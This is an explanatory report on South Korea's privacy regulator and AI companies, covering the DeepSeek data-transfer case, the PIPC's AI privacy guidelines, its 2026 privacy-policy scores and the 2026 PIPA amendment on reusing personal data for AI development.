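Less than three months after the March decision, the PIPC finished a preliminary inspection of four companies that use AI in specific products. Asia Business Daily's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* ("Gaebowi" is the PIPC's Korean nickname) describes the results for each company.

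SK Telecom's assistant A. (pronounced "A-dot") summarises phone calls and interprets between languages. The system that stored the call transcripts kept no access logs, so the company could not have checked who had opened them. The law requires such logs, and the PIPC recommended that SK Telecom correct this. It also advised the company to keep the transcripts for a shorter time and do more to hide the identities of the people in them.

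Snow, a Naver subsidiary that makes AI profile pictures, had not checked the outside software components in its app closely enough. Those components could send users' data somewhere unintended. VUNO, whose software reads medical images, had broken no rules on collecting and processing data.

The case of the translation service DeepL most closely matches the March case. DeepL trained its AI on the text users entered and had people review that text, but did not clearly tell users about either. It corrected its notice during the inspection, so the PIPC made no recommendation about it.

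DeepL's case may also help explain why only six of the ten companies that the PIPC reportedly inspected before March 2024 received recommendations. Some of the other four could have had similar problems and fixed them in time. There is no direct evidence that they did, but the possibility makes a company's absence from the list of six weak evidence of good practice.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025 and suspended new downloads a month later, after the PIPC began to investigate. The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy.

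Some of this was technical information about devices, networks and the app. But DeepSeek had also sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek answered that Volcano was a separate legal entity and that it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The PIPC did not accept that this required sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

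Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports a PIPC estimate that the transfers may have affected about 1.5 million users. The figure looks far too high. It appears to multiply about 50,000 daily users by 30 days, which would count someone who opened the app every day 30 times. The actual number of people could be as low as about 50,000.

The PIPC found several other problems:

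- DeepSeek used prompts for AI training without explaining this properly or offering an opt-out. It added one on 17 March.
- Its privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English and left out how the company destroyed data. (The PIPC had found much the same with OpenAI's English-only policy in 2023.)
- The company claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but did not check ages at sign-up.
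- Its policy listed users' keyboard patterns and rhythms among the data it collected. DeepSeek said that it had never collected them and had written the clause too early, while still designing the service.

The PIPC issued a corrective recommendation that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano and publish a privacy policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted, it would have 60 days to report on its progress, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up inspections, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025).

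DeepSeek returned to the app stores on 28 April, five days after the commissioners' vote. In its new Korean policy, it named the four foreign recipients and told users they could refuse the transfer. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls this partial acceptance, because a PIPC official said the commission had not yet verified that the prompts had been deleted.

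In November 2025 the PIPC presented the DeepSeek case in the final round of a government competition for good administrative practice. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025) describes the presentation as covering DeepSeek's voluntary suspension and corrective steps, so the PIPC was presumably satisfied with those steps by then. Public accounts still don't establish that Volcano deleted the prompts.

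#### Why DeepSeek got the stronger measure

The PIPC treated DeepSeek differently mainly because it found that the company had broken the law. Nam Seok, who led the PIPC's investigation division, told reporters that ChatGPT and other services also transferred data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission. In March 2024, by contrast, the PIPC had found weak safeguards and unclear notices at companies that generally met PIPA's basic requirements. PIPA has no explicit rule on how thoroughly a developer must filter web text before training, so weak filtering is harder to call a violation than an undisclosed transfer.

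Where DeepSeek had the same problem as OpenAI, Google and Meta, the PIPC treated it in roughly the same way. Suspicion of China may well have made the inspection more urgent, but it doesn't seem to explain the difference in treatment. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the PIPC used both measures in the DeepSeek case. It issued a corrective recommendation on the transfers, the prompts and the missing Korean policy. On training data, it only advised DeepSeek to follow the protections from March 2024, and it also only gave advice on overall security and the need for a local representative.

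### From six companies to general guidance

The March 2024 recommendations applied to six companies. The PIPC later gave similar advice to everyone who builds or runs AI services, first in a model for managing AI privacy risks (19 December 2024) and then in guidelines on generative AI (6 August 2025). Shin & Kim describe the risk model as a four-step procedure in which a company works out what the AI is for, identifies the risks, measures how likely and serious they are, and chooses protections. The guidelines cover a generative AI system from setting its purpose through planning and training to deployment.

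Most of the PIPC's concerns from March 2024 reappear in one or both documents:

| Concern in March 2024 | December 2024 model | August 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers in training data | Record where data came from; minimise, disguise and deduplicate it | Remove or disguise sensitive data before training; leave out public content marked "no scraping" |
| Chatbots revealing personal data | Fine-tune the model; filter inputs and outputs; have a team try to break the protections | Use similar filters and fine-tuning; guard against attacks that reconstruct training data |
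| Reporting and fixing problems | Set up a way for people to report problems and a plan for responding | Offer an accessible reporting channel; fix known privacy risks before release |
| Poor notice to users | Publish a policy on acceptable use | Explain data handling in privacy policies, FAQs and similar material |
| Different safeguards on the same model | Settle each company's responsibilities when using another company's model | Control access through outside connections; protect linked databases |

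Some of the additions are practical improvements. Deduplication makes memorisation less likely, and records of where data came from let a developer use the PIPC's lists of exposed pages.

One of the most concrete requests in March 2024 was for a separate warning that a person may read the conversation. Shin & Kim's summary of the 2025 guidelines covers transparency in general but doesn't mention such a warning, though the full guidelines may well address it.

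Neither document creates a new penalty. They explain how the PIPC interprets PIPA and recommend good practices, so a company that ignores a piece of advice does not automatically break the law. But it would have a harder time arguing in a later investigation that it had not known what the PIPC expected.

The 2025 guidelines let a company train on users' conversations under the original legal basis only if training fits the purpose it collected them for. Otherwise, the company must show a close enough connection to that purpose, pseudonymise or anonymise the data, or find a separate legal basis. Pseudonymised data cannot identify anyone without additional information, while anonymised data cannot reasonably identify anyone at all. The 2026 amendment to PIPA adds another option for data that would lose its value if pseudonymised or anonymised.

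### Privacy policies in 2026

On 4 March 2026, the PIPC met eleven generative AI companies to discuss its latest evaluation of privacy policies. The meeting was the closest thing to a public progress check, and all six companies from 2024 attended, along with Kakao, SK Telecom, LG Uplus, NC AI and Scatter Lab.

The average score across the seven sectors in the 2025 evaluation was 71, up from 57.9 across a different group of sectors the year before. Generative AI did worse than average, as these figures from Asia Business Daily show:

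| Generative AI services | Appropriateness | Readability | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.6 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Korean | 44.6 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Foreign | 28.3 | 10.8 | 9.0 |

Generative AI scored 3.7 points below the average for all sectors on appropriateness, and lowest of any sector on readability and accessibility. If the three scores add up to the total, as they seem to, the sector scored about 60. Korean services would have about 72, slightly above the overall average, and foreign services about 48, so the sector's poor result comes largely from foreign companies. The newspaper does not give scores for individual companies such as OpenAI or Google.

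Some policies gave overly broad descriptions of the data the company collected, gave no legal basis for using it or were vague about how long the company kept it. Others named the recipients of data only as "partners" or "service providers". Some companies explained users' rights only in English or were slow to handle complaints, and a few mobile apps made people log in before they could read the policy. Digital Today adds that some policies were full of long passages that read like translations.

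Many of these issues had already come up in 2024, when the PIPC asked companies to explain more fully how they handled personal data and to give clearer information about their use of conversations. Two years later, the agenda still included how to describe the use of prompts in training. The companies told the PIPC that the technology made data processing complicated and that it was hard to coordinate Korean policies with global headquarters. They agreed that users needed clearer explanations, and some comments at the meeting suggested giving more specific information on training, retention and opt-outs.

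This suggests that transparency, the easiest part of the 2024 recommendations to check from outside, was still a weakness of the industry. It does not prove that the six ignored the recommendations. The evaluation covered written policies, and a company could have added a good warning to its chat screen while leaving a poor policy in place. The evaluation also could not show whether a developer had improved its filters for resident registration numbers.

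The PIPC promised to update the guidelines on writing privacy policies, issue recommendations to companies that needed to improve and carry out a new assessment in 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026) treats the recommendations as issued on the day of the meeting, while Asia Business Daily describes them as still to come. The PIPC's website also lists "Privacy Guidelines for Generative AI Service Users".

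### The August 2026 amendment

On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment to PIPA that lets companies reuse personal data for AI development without new consent, if the PIPC approves. The amendment grew out of two members' bills from early 2025. The PIPC attributes the change to developers' demand for better data and to its experience with temporary exemptions. Neither the PIPC nor the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee (BKL), which analysed the text article by article, presents the amendment as a result of the March 2024 inspection.

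Suppose a phone company recorded customers' calls to handle complaints and now wants to use the recordings to train software that detects voice phishing, in which fraudsters pose as officials or bank staff. The company can remove the callers' names, but disguising their voices could destroy the speech patterns the software needs to learn. Under the old rules, the company would need new consent from the callers, another legal basis or a place in a regulatory sandbox, which temporarily exempts particular projects from some rules.

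Under the amendment, the company can ask the PIPC for permission. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026) lists three requirements, all of which the company must meet:

1. Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make it difficult to develop the technology.
2. The company has safeguards that meet standards set by presidential decree.
3. The project serves the public interest, protects the people concerned or others, or benefits society, and the risk of unjustified harm to anyone's interests is clearly low.

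PIPC's press release *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), an unofficial English translation, puts "or" between two conditions, the difficulty of using disguised data and the public interest. This makes the law look much looser than it is. MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026), which summarises the Korean statement, uses "and", as BKL does.

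The PIPC can attach conditions to its approval and decides in each case which parts of PIPA to set aside. The rules it can waive include limits on using data for a new purpose, duties to notify people, and restrictions on sensitive data and unique identifiers. BKL describes part of this list as "Articles 23 through 25". Read literally, that range would include Article 24-2, the strict rule on resident registration numbers, but BKL does not discuss those numbers separately.

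For riskier projects, the company must assess the risks and submit the results before the PIPC decides. Approved companies must describe the new use in their privacy policies. The PIPC must publish who applied, the main points it reviewed and a summary of any risk assessment. It must also stop the processing if a company obtained approval dishonestly, no longer meets the requirements, breaks a condition or, without good reason, waits more than six months to start.

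The amendment covers only new uses of data that a company has already collected lawfully. BKL notes that new collection and sharing with third parties need separate analysis. The amendment does not settle whether developers can collect personal data from the open web, an issue on which KISA's Jang wanted an explicit provision. A chatbot company could apply to reuse stored conversations, but improving its chatbot would probably be a weak argument for public benefit.

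The government promulgated the amendment on 8 September 2026 as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to Yu-mi Jang's *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* (2026) in ZDNet Korea. The PIPC published a draft decree with the detailed rules on 23 November. It would require companies to name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once they no longer need it, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026). Riskier projects would also need a prior risk assessment and strict control over who can see and use the data, according to its follow-up article, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려* (2026).

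#### Arguments for and against

The case for the amendment is good where data loses its value when disguised. A delivery robot has to learn from video of how people move, and blurring can remove the details it needs to predict where a pedestrian will go. The sandbox let companies do such work, but only under exemptions that last two to four years. The PIPC also argues that industry promotion laws do not protect privacy well enough and that the exception belongs in the general privacy law, under a regulator whose job is to protect personal data.

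Kyoungsic Min, who represents the privacy professionals' association IAPP in South Korea, sees a problem with giving the PIPC so much discretion. In *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, Min (2026) argues that the amendment moves the decision from companies, which would otherwise be accountable within enforceable limits, to the regulator, and he asks who supervises the regulator.

Publishing the applications helps a little, because outsiders can criticise a bad decision. But they will see only a summary of the risk assessment, and BKL already advises applicants to consider which trade secrets to keep out of the published material. The shorter procedure for projects similar to ones already approved is a further concern, because if the PIPC is too generous to the first company in a field, later applicants can cite that decision to get a lighter review.

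In *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, Eun-gu Kwon (2026), a patent attorney who broadly supports sandboxes, discusses three sandbox projects from 2026: a system that films trauma patients, many of them unconscious, and asks for consent afterwards; delivery robots that use unblurred video; and software that detects voice phishing. He accepts that all three serve the public, but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers who bear the risk never applied to take part. He wants companies to test their privacy protections as seriously as their technology.

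The amendment has the same problem. A company must disclose the new use in its privacy policy, but someone who was recorded when they called one of its customers has no reason to read that policy.
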